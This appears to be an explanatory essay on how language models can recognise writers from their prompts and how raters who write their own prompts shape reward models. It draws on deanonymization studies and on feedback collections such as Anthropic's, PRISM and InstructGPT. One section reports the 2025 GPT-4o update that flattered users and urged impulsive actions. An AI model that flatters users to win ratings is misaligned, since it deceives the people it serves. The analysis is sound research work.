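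A rewrite that also changes the subject matter can hide the author better, at least in longer texts. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that compares measures of style and has a language model weigh them to decide whether a known journalist wrote a given news article. It reached an F1 score of 0.827 on ordinary articles, and plain paraphrasing reduced this only to 0.762. Zhang and Zhang then had the system explain which features had revealed the author, such as specialist vocabulary or a recurring theme, and told the rewriting model to change those. The score fell to 0.561, which they describe as nearly random. They checked that the rewritten articles kept most of their meaning. However, a rewrite can change many details in a news article without losing the story, but few in a fifteen-word prompt.

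### Naming a writer without any training

All the systems so far need labeled examples of each person's writing. In 2026 it became clear that the strongest general language models can sometimes identify a writer without them, because they have already read the person's work. In April the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's new model, 125 words from an unpublished draft about a television series and asked who had written them, and it named her. She describes this and further tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model also recognized her from a report on a pupil's progress, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. A friend who pasted the draft into Claude on another computer got the same answer, so the model hadn't identified her from her account details.

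Other writers soon reported similar results. The columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction chapter to identify her, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers got the same result with part of a 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the model may have trained on the book. The example closest to a prompt is in *claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author had written standing instructions telling Claude how to behave, and Opus 4.7 identified the author from those alone, even without the location and some of the most revealing preferences.

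People are more likely to write about a chatbot recognizing them than about it failing to, so these reports are weak evidence of how often recognition happens. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, measured the rate on thousands of texts. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, with no web search, writing samples or list of candidates. Their best test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or a record of who wrote each one, so no model could have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When Desai and colleagues added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt for 2,000 of the reviews, accuracy rose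 from 55% to 76%. The best possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Reddit comments are closer to prompts in length and tone. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent comments overall. Its accuracy was 69% for comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and about 2% for comments by people who had not posted there. Desai and colleagues also had models rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3, given only the name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. More reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to the model and did little for unfamiliar ones.

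Topic also contributes to this kind of recognition but doesn't fully explain it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, five keywords about each of 34 new papers on language technology and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76% of the papers. The full text contains the authors' style, but it also contains more of their ideas and usually some references to their earlier work.

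A model with web access can also identify people from the facts they mention about themselves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, in which an AI interviewed 125 scientists about how they use AI. The researchers selected the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, and judged that their agent had correctly identified nine of them. In another experiment, they linked Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to the same users' comments in specialist ones. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough to be right nine times out of ten. It linked 3% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

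### Unknown writers in a small group

A model would not recognize the names of most paid raters. Piper gave Opus 4.7 passages by friends who had published little under their real names, and it could not identify them. When she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat group, it wrongly guessed two other members, both of whom had a presence on the internet. Piper thinks that friends pick up each other's turns of phrase. If she's right, colleagues who work from the same instructions may also come to sound alike, which would make them harder to tell apart.

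A model can recognize a rater without a name by matching a prompt to earlier ones from the same person, but it needs examples of each person's writing to do this. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) show how much these examples matter in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*. They asked three small open models to attribute posts by bloggers from 2004, at first giving them only anonymous labels to choose from. With 15 possible authors, the best model was right 8.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing, as expected given that a label contains no information about anyone's style. The results improved when the researchers supplied a writing sample for each author. In an earlier study that Habib and colleagues summarize, GPT-4, a much more capable model, reached an F1 score of 84% with such samples.

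More writing samples improve recognition further. In Zhang and Zhang's test on news articles, ten articles by the target journalist gave an F1 score of 0.674, and 500 gave the 0.827 reported above, with little improvement after about 300. Picking the right one of three journalists was harder, and the score rose from 0.312 with ten articles each to 0.595 with 500.

The impressive results for published writers and the more modest ones for unknown writers therefore measure different abilities. A model can name Kelsey Piper only if it remembers her published work, and a larger model trained on more of the internet will remember more such work. Telling Maya from 50 colleagues instead requires a system that learns from a few dozen of her prompts. A simple word-counting classifier from PromptPrint can do that fairly well.

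### What carries over to paid raters

None of these studies used prompts written by paid raters, so any conclusion about paid raters is an inference. WildChat's users brought their own problems and wrote whatever they liked, while raters write prompts as a job, often under instructions about what to ask.

Two features of annotation work should make recognition easier. First, a developer's pool of annotators may be much smaller than the 830 candidates in PromptPrint. Second, someone who writes prompts every working day soon produces hundreds of them, and in PromptPrint's test with only 100 candidates, accuracy was still rising at 20 prompts per person. A rater may also hold a conversation of several turns before choosing between two answers, which gives a model more text to use. In PromptAnonBench, the embedding-based methods generally did better on longer conversations.

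Assigning topics should make prompt writers harder to recognize, because a writer's choice of topic is a clue that survives rewriting. The best evidence comes from scientific papers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, one of them real. The model gave a confidence level for each, and the researchers made a shortlist of the fewest names that together held half of the total confidence. When the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. When they worked on closely related problems, it averaged 2.8 names and included the true author only 51% of the time. Picking 2.8 of the five names at random would include the true author 56% of the time, so by this measure the model did no better than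 chance. When the candidates' fields matched more loosely, it still did clearly better than chance.

Abstracts are formal and may have been edited by several people, so they probably show less personal style than prompts do. In Chen and colleagues' study, surface habits alone were enough to identify the four annotators well above chance, even though all four wrote about the same sentence pairs. If the topic were fixed, a model would probably recognize a rater from a single prompt much less often than PromptPrint's figures for a pool of the same size, but still more often than chance.

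Raters who have a chatbot draft their prompts would be harder still to recognize by style. The models that Desai and colleagues tested could name the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the published peer reviews that a detector judged to be AI-written. Assigning topics, however, can also make raters easier to recognize if the developer gives each subject to the people who know it. If only two people in a pool of 100 are chemists, a question about reaction rates narrows the possible authors to those two, however it is worded.

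## Feedback collection in which the rater writes the prompt

A prompt that reveals its author helps a model guess its rater only if the author also does the rating. Since 2022, developers and researchers have had the same person write messages and judge the answers in some collections, and have given the two jobs to different people in others. The collections also differ in how many people do most of the work, which matters because a person is much easier to recognize from hundreds of prompts than from five.

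### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In Anthropic's 2022 data, the crowdworker who wrote a message also chose between two replies to it, then continued the conversation from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 more from "red-teaming", in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

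Because the chosen reply stays in the conversation, the text soon contains evidence of the rater's taste as well as her style. If Maya has picked the shorter reply twice, a model has two short replies in its context when it writes the third. It could infer that she likes short replies without recognizing her. One result weakly suggests that this evidence didn't help much in practice. Anthropic's reward models predicted the workers' choices slightly better at the first turn than at later turns, where their accuracy hardly changed. If earlier choices had revealed a lot about the rater, accuracy should have risen as the conversation went on. But later choices may be harder to predict for other reasons, which could hide a gain.

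When Anthropic reviewed the quality of the work, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. The company judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on their choices between replies. Writing was easier to check, and Anthropic guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also have better judgment. It kept working with those who did well, and eventually about 30 "select" workers regularly received the high-priority tasks.

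About half of the select workers came from Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour, and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, so about 15 people did most of the work.

Anthropic did not publish a count for each worker, but if 20 people had made 80% of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, they would have averaged about 4,700 each, in nearly 1,200 conversations. The true figures are probably lower, because the workforce changed during the project. But Patel and colleagues' classifier needed only 16 training prompts per person to pick out most WildChat users, so even far lower figures could leave a model with plenty of each person's writing.

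The company also told its workers to avoid repeating themselves, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this led experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations. A prolific worker could then be harder to recognize by a favourite subject, or easier to recognize if nobody else asks such unusual questions.

In the last phase, which took about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly once a week on new comparisons and then had workers talk to the new versions. Many of the workers talking to each new version had therefore probably made the comparisons it had just been trained on. A habit that those 15 or 30 people liked would keep winning comparisons, whether or not anyone else liked it.

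Anthropic also let its Upwork workers rewrite one of the model's replies, and stored the rewrite as the winner over the original. This affected less than 10% of the comparisons from the last phase, or at most about 2,200. In these comparisons, the annotator's own wording appears in the winning answer as well as in the prompt, much as an OpenBookQA writer's wording appeared in the answer choices.

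### Two datasets that keep track of the rater

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, also had people judge answers to their own prompts, but spread the work evenly. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, and asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. They collected 8,011 conversations, and any 20 participants supplied only about 1.5% of them.

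Up to four chatbots answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participant also wrote every later message, and the chatbot with the highest score gave two answers to each. A pseudonymous ID links each score to the participant's other scores and to a survey about them, so researchers can study how raters differ.

Six conversations per person give a model much less to learn from than Anthropic's data does. They may still allow some recognition, since Patel and colleagues' classifier did far better than chance with only five prompts from each person. A prompt can also reveal what kind of person wrote it. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that people's backgrounds somewhat influenced which topics they raised. But a varied group of people raised each topic, so the topic alone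 is a poor guide to who wrote the prompt.

*Community Alignment*, a dataset from Meta, is more useful for separating the two roles. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected 233,319 choices from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who picked the best of four answers each time. Each annotator began with prompts that the researchers had prepared with the help of a language model, then wrote their own. Researchers can use the prepared prompts to measure how much people disagree about answers to the same request, while the annotators' own prompts cover more of what people really ask. Half of the annotators completed 26 conversations or fewer and the busiest completed 249, so even the 20 busiest together supplied less than a tenth of the data.

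Suppose Maya takes part. She might first judge four answers to a request for help with a luxury hair salon chain's culture statement, an example from the researchers' instructions for generating prompts. At least ten people judged the same set of answers for 2,582 of the prompts. A model can't use such a prompt to identify which of them is judging, although the prompt's language points to a country. Later Maya writes her own prompt, "Hiya, why do cats knead blankets??", and judges four answers to it.

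Researchers can now compare a person's choices on their own prompts with their choices on other people's. If Maya prefers short answers about hair salons as well as about cats, she probably likes brevity in general, and a model that links "Hiya" to short answers has learned something about her. If she prefers them only after her own prompts, something about those prompts may have made short answers more suitable. Neither PRISM nor Anthropic's data allows this check, because the only person who rated each prompt's answers also wrote the prompt.

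A researcher could also follow Geva and colleagues and add the annotator's ID to a reward model's input. The ID should help on the prepared prompts wherever raters' tastes differ, since the text doesn't identify the rater. If it helps less on prompts the annotators wrote themselves, one explanation would be that those prompts already identify the rater.

The comparison has weaknesses. The prepared prompts always came first, so practice or boredom could affect later choices. The topics also differ, since the researchers kept politics and health out of the prepared prompts but invited annotators to write about their values, including politics and religion. Only the opening turns are comparable, because annotators wrote every later message themselves, even in conversations that started from a prepared prompt. The biggest gap is that no other annotator judged the answers to Maya's prompts, so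 *Community Alignment* can show how Maya behaves when she isn't the author but not what happens to a model when someone else rates the answers to her prompts.

Anthropic's public data would be harder to study even in this limited way. Zhang and colleagues, comparing datasets, attribute it to 115 annotators but list it as not broken down by annotator. Outside researchers can therefore examine individual raters in the two collections where the work was spread widely, but not in Anthropic's, where a few people did most of it.

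### Collections that divide the jobs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI mostly separated prompt writing from rating when it built InstructGPT. Of the roughly 33,000 prompts for training the reward model, 80% came from customers who were trying out an earlier version, and OpenAI's contractors wrote the other 20%. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced 6 to 36.

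A customer's writing habits couldn't reveal the rater's identity in this arrangement, because the customer didn't rate. Customers supplied about five prompts each on average, which implies roughly 5,000 people, and OpenAI used no more than 200 prompts from any one of them. It also kept each customer's prompts in a single part of the data, so it tested the reward model on prompts from people whose prompts weren't in the training data. This split is annotator-disjoint for prompt writers but not for raters.

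A prompt can still carry a little information about its rater, for two reasons. First, a contractor may have ranked answers to a prompt they had written themselves. If OpenAI handed out the contractors' prompts at random among 40 people, this would have happened for about one in 200 of all prompts. Second, OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, so a question about chemistry was more likely to end up with a contractor who knew chemistry. The subject of a prompt can therefore be evidence of who rated it, even when someone else wrote it.

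Google similarly divided the work for LaMDA, a chatbot from the same period, but in live conversations. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with it, each 14 to 30 turns long, about anything they liked. Other crowdworkers, who had taken no part in the conversations, then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Five raters judged each reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three agreed. As Bai and colleagues point out, the raters gave absolute ratings rather than choosing between two replies. So LaMDA shows that a developer can separate the two jobs for long conversations, but not how doing so would affect a reward model that learns from comparisons.

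OpenAssistant, an open project with more than 13,500 volunteers, split the work into even smaller pieces. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes separate tasks for writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the user, labeling messages and ranking replies, so one conversation could contain several people's writing. The published settings required three independent rankings for each set of replies. The project combined these by accepting the strongest majorities first and skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the result is A, B, C, because all three put A and B above C and two put A above B. If one of the three rankers had also written the prompt, the other two could outvote that person.

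Volunteers also wrote nearly all of the assistant's replies, so their personal habits could appear in the answers, as annotators' habits did in the older datasets for language understanding. Kilcher and colleagues warn that a small number of very active volunteers contributed a significant share of the data, even though the project had thousands of contributors.

Comparing a model trained on one of these collections with a model trained on Anthropic's data would not isolate the effect of dividing the jobs, because the collections also gave raters different instructions. Anthropic largely let its workers decide what counts as helpful, and *Community Alignment* told annotators to rely only on their own opinion. OpenAI asked contractors to work out what the customer wanted and gave them detailed criteria, and OpenAssistant told volunteers not to rank by personal belief. Raters who follow a common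 standard should differ less from each other, so a model would gain less by identifying them. If the model trained on OpenAI's data catered less to individual tastes, either the division of the jobs or the instructions could be the reason.

### Users who judge answers to their own questions

When ordinary users give feedback, the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, is a well-documented example. A visitor writes a prompt, and two chatbots answer under the names "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

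The site ranks chatbots from the votes with methods that include the Bradley–Terry formula, which here scores each chatbot instead of each answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted more than 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with expert raters. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site had collected over 3 million votes from millions of participants. That averages only a vote or two per person, so a model would have little chance to learn most visitors' individual habits, though it could still learn what kinds of people vote there.

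ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Collection | Who writes the opening prompt | Who writes the later messages | Who rates | How the work is spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | A crowdworker | The same crowdworker | The same crowdworker | About 20 people supplied 80% when Anthropic reviewed them |
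| PRISM | A participant | The same participant | The same participant | 1,500 people, about six conversations each |
| *Community Alignment*, prepared prompts | Researchers, with a language model | The annotator | The annotator | 3,603 people in the whole dataset; median 26 conversations, maximum 249 |
| *Community Alignment*, own prompts | The annotator | The same annotator | The same annotator | The same people |
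| InstructGPT | Customers (80%) or contractors (20%) | Nobody | Usually one contractor | About 40 raters |
| LaMDA | A crowdworker | The same crowdworker | Five other crowdworkers per reply | 6,400 conversations |
| OpenAssistant | A volunteer | Any volunteer | Three volunteers | Over 13,500 people, but a few very active ones |
| Chatbot Arena | A visitor | The same visitor | The same visitor | Millions of people, over 3 million votes |
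| ChatGPT thumbs | A user | The same user | The same user | The general public |

Unlike a comparison, a thumbs rating judges one answer on its own. Some users click thumbs-up on nearly everything, and others click only when they are annoyed. A model that predicts these ratings can therefore do better by recognizing a generous user, even one with ordinary tastes. This is mostly harmless, because generosity raises the predicted score of every answer to a prompt by about the same amount, so it doesn't change which answer the policy should give. Differences in taste do change which answer it should give, in thumbs ratings as much as in comparisons. Generosity also affects the slider scores in PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

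### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and in 2025 it had to withdraw an update that relied on them too much. The update, released on April 25, was a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

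In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely the thumbs ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI also said that these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

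OpenAI's own account links feedback from people who wrote the prompts to a model that flattered them too much. That fits John Schulman's guess that having the same person write prompts and rate answers encourages sycophancy, but it doesn't test the guess. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it did not report what other people would have thought of the same answers, though they might have liked the flattery too.

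The rollback also doesn't show that the model recognized individual users. OpenAI described a general shift towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. A model can make that shift without recognizing who is asking, because praise gets more thumbs-ups on average. Evidence of recognition would be a model that flatters users who reward flattery and stays blunt with those who don't, telling them apart by how they write. OpenAI's accounts contain no such result. Learning one person's taste through this kind of training would also be much harder than it was for Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers, because OpenAI has so many users and each supplies a tiny part of the data.

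The episode does show how much the source of feedback had changed. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from its customers but paid contractors to rate the answers. By 2025 it was also training on the customers' own ratings. Developers who do this can't have someone else do the rating without losing the signal, because another person's thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user was satisfied.

### Why developers join the jobs

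One obvious reason to have the rater write the prompt is cost. Someone who has just written a prompt can judge two answers almost at once, while a new rater has to read the prompt first and, in a long conversation, everything that came before it. Each additional rater adds to the expense. LaMDA's 6,400 conversations had 121,000 turns, and if about half of these were the chatbot's, five raters per reply made roughly 300,000 judgments. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge each of most InstructGPT comparisons. Feedback from ordinary users is cheaper still, since they write prompts for their own purposes and rate the answers without pay.

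Live conversation is also easier to run when the same person writes the messages and rates the replies. In Anthropic's design, someone had to choose a reply before the conversation could continue. If another rater made that choice, the worker would have to wait at every turn and then continue from a reply she might not have picked. LaMDA avoided the delay by collecting ratings separately from the conversation, and OpenAssistant avoided it by letting any volunteer write the next message. Chatting and picking the better reply also met Bai and colleagues' aim of making the task as intuitive and familiar as possible. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are hard to put into rules.

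A rater who wrote the prompt also knows what she wanted. If she asked for a short poem for her sister, for example, she knows which of two poems her sister would like. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their contractors could misread what a customer intended because they had only the prompt to go by.

Cost and convenience also help explain why so few people do so much of the work. Anthropic's best workers already knew the task, and the company was in touch with them every day. OpenAI kept its team of contractors small because this made it easier to communicate closely with people doing the job full time. A small, experienced team is easier to train and supervise, but it also gives a model many examples of each person's writing. When team members rate responses to their own prompts, those examples are paired with the same person's preferences.

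## How differences between raters enter a reward model

Recognizing Maya from her prompts helps a model only if her choices differ from other people's in a way the model can predict. Disagreement between raters isn't enough, because people also misread answers, click carelessly and change their minds. If Maya chose between short and long answers by tossing a coin, knowing that she was the rater wouldn't help the model predict her choice.

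### What raters disagree about

Much of the disagreement comes from taste or from vague requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared the same two answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. A pair counted as divergent if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

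They then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted them by cause. The table gives the main causes. One disagreement can have several.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
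| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Its two answers are 356 and 53 words long, so Maya's preference for short answers is a realistic example of how raters differ.

The three researchers who did the sorting had to use judgment, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts also don't show whether the same annotator prefers the shorter answer every time, and a model would need that consistency to predict the person's choices.

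People also disagree when they ask the same thing. In PRISM, where participants scored answers to their own prompts, Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Preferences differed within such groups, but at most four of the 21 chatbots answered each opening prompt, so people who asked the same thing may have judged different answers.

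The chatbots' overall rankings also depended on who scored them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the whole sample, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot between random samples.

### Telling the model who is judging

A more direct test of whether raters differ predictably is to give a model the rater's identity and see whether its predictions improve. Geva and colleagues did this for people who wrote examples, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues did it for people who only labeled them (*You Are What You Annotate*, 2023).

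They gave each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit that person's labels. The model adds this embedding to its representation of the text, multiplied by a weight

α = (W₁s) · (W₂a),

where s represents the text, a represents the annotator, and training also sets the matrices W₁ and W₂. The weight lets the annotator's identity matter a lot for one text and very little for another. The table shows how often BERT-base predicted an annotator's label correctly on the five datasets with more than 50 annotators.

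| What annotators judged | Text only | Text and annotator embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 40.8% | 44.2% |
| Whether a tweet is hateful | 75.1% | 75.7% |

The annotator's identity added about four points on the humor task, which is the most similar to choosing between two chatbot answers. Even that gain may overstate the role of taste, because annotators could also declare a tie, and some probably do so more often than others. Part of the 13-point gain on sentiment could likewise come from some annotators calling more texts negative in general, a habit that changes their labels without changing which of two texts they would prefer.

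The gains disappeared when Deng and colleagues tested the model on annotators it had not trained on. For sentiment, accuracy was 43.9% from the text alone and 40.8% with the annotator embedding. The embeddings had captured information specific to the people in the training data.

Annotator identity helped much less in a test on actual comparisons of model-written text. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the five most active annotators from a collection of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one reward model on everyone's choices and others that accounted for who made each choice, including a separate model for each annotator. Nearly all the models did about equally well.

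At least one of the five annotators differed from the others on 49% of the comparisons. But the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for a personal model to improve. Dong and colleagues found large gains only on artificial datasets, where simulated users had strongly opposed tastes and never contradicted themselves.

### Two years after PRISM

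The best test with real chatbot users also showed a small gain. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later. They had trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the original PRISM feedback. One version learned from everyone's preferences together. The other also had an embedding for each participant, so it could adapt its answers to whoever was using it. Both learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

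Participants then wrote new prompts and, without knowing which model was which, compared the two versions with the original Llama and with a model given a written description of the participant. The table leaves out the model given the description.

| Measure | Original Llama | Trained on pooled preferences | Trained with each person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best after one answer | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
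| Rating after a conversation, compared with original (100-point scale) | – | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly price people would pay, compared with original | – | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

Pooled training accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adding identity raised ratings by a further 1.5 points, a statistically significant gain. Its advantage in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and how often people ranked each version first after a full conversation did not differ significantly.

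The small gain may be due to how little data each person had supplied, only about six conversations. Inconsistency may also have contributed. When participants both scored and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favorite only 68.8% of the time. Changing tastes are a less likely reason, since 92% agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still described them.

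But the pooled version may also have learned some individual tastes without an ID. Kirk and colleagues note that people's preferences partly follow the kinds of prompts they write, so training on everyone's data can teach a model "query-dependent preference patterns". If so, the 1.5 points measure only what the ID added beyond what the model could already infer from the prompt. Geva and colleagues' small gains from writer IDs are ambiguous in the same way.

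The prompt may not reveal all of a user's preferences. In an experiment on PRISM described in *P-GenRM* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model consistently judged answers more accurately when it was given a description of those preferences, so it had not worked them all out from the prompt. However, o3 had not been trained on these users' choices, and a reward model that had been could learn more from the same wording.

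### What a reward model learns without names

Suppose a reward model has no rater IDs and learns to predict ratings such as PRISM's slider scores. With enough data, its best prediction for an answer is an average of the raters' scores, weighted by how likely each person is to have judged that prompt:

R(x, y) = Σ_z P(z | x) · r(x, y, z).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and z stands for each rater in turn. P(z | x) is the probability that rater z judged an answer to prompt x, and r(x, y, z) is the score this rater would give. The formula assumes that the answer gives no further clue about who the rater is, which is reasonable if a chatbot wrote the answer without adapting it to anyone.

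For comparisons, the model averages choices instead of scores:

P(A beats B | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(z picks A over B | x).

The reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores to match the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores then reflect how often raters prefer an answer, but lose some information about how strongly they prefer it. If nine raters like A slightly better and one finds it awful, A can still win most comparisons even though B has the higher average rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training on comparisons combines raters' hidden differences by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

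If a developer assigns raters at random, P(z | x) is the same for every prompt. Opposite tastes then cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the shared reward model gives both answers about the same score.

When annotators rate comparisons they wrote themselves, P(z | x) is the probability that z wrote x. Any feature that helps a classifier recognize an author therefore also changes the weights in the average. It is enough for the reward model to learn that certain wording goes with certain choices, even if it never identifies the author.

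### Maya and Omar

Suppose Maya and a colleague, Omar, each write half the prompts and rate the answers to the prompts they wrote. Maya picks the shorter answer 80% of the time, and Omar 20%. "Hiya" appears in 72% of Maya's prompts and 8% of Omar's.

When a prompt contains "Hiya", the chance that Maya wrote it is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. The chance that the short answer wins is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. To predict that probability, the reward model has to score the short answer ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 points higher than the long one.

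| Prompt | Chance that Maya wrote it | Chance that the short answer wins | Which answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Hiya" | 90% | 74% | Short, by 1.05 |
| Without "Hiya" | 23% | 34% | Long, by 0.66 |
| Any prompt, if the model ignores the greeting | 50% | 50% | Neither |

A reward model predicts these choices correctly 69% of the time if it uses the greeting, and no better than chance if it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the model to use the greeting, even though the greeting is unrelated to how much detail the question needs.

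Suppose Ines, who has never rated anything, asks the finished chatbot, "Hiya, how does a mortgage work?" The reward model scored short answers higher for prompts like hers, so a policy trained on those scores will tend to give her a short one. She gets the length Maya prefers because she uses the same greeting as Maya, even if she wanted a full explanation and the greeting had nothing to do with her question.

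The guess could also be right. If most people who write "Hiya" are in a casual mood and want something brief, the reward model has learned something useful about users in general. Data from two raters isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, but data from many raters can help. If ten more people write as many prompts as Maya and use "Hiya" as often, but have no preference about length, the chance that a short answer wins after "Hiya" falls from 74% to 52%. A personal habit therefore matters most in a small pool, or in a large one where a few people do most of the work.

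A developer could easily miss this pattern. Short and long answers win equally often in Maya and Omar's data, so a check for a general length bias would not reveal it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes a training method that, among other things, penalizes a reward model if its scores correlate with features such as length or tone. Across all the prompts, the correlation with length would be close to zero, because the preference for short answers after "Hiya" almost exactly offsets the preference for long ones elsewhere.

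Topic can change the weights in the same way as style, though topics in PRISM gave only modest clues about the participants. After Kirk and colleagues accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients linking people's characteristics to their topics were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and participants from the United States asked more about abortion. In 84% of the small groups of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically varied as a random sample.

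Real reward models don't match the ideal average exactly. When raters are split, that average should give the two answers similar scores. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, it scored the two answers 1.34 points apart where annotators strongly disagreed and 1.57 points apart where they agreed. Combining the ratings hides the split from the model, but models that learned from each annotator's judgment separately were also poor at distinguishing contested pairs. The formula therefore shows what training encourages a model to learn, but a real model may not learn it.

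### How much a reward model fits its own raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a test of how closely a reward model can fit the people who trained it. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out labelers 69.6% of the time.

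The difference of 2.8 points is small. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted an unfamiliar labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler's choice would have. OpenAI also hired labelers who had neither produced training data nor taken its screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's about as strongly as the original labelers did.

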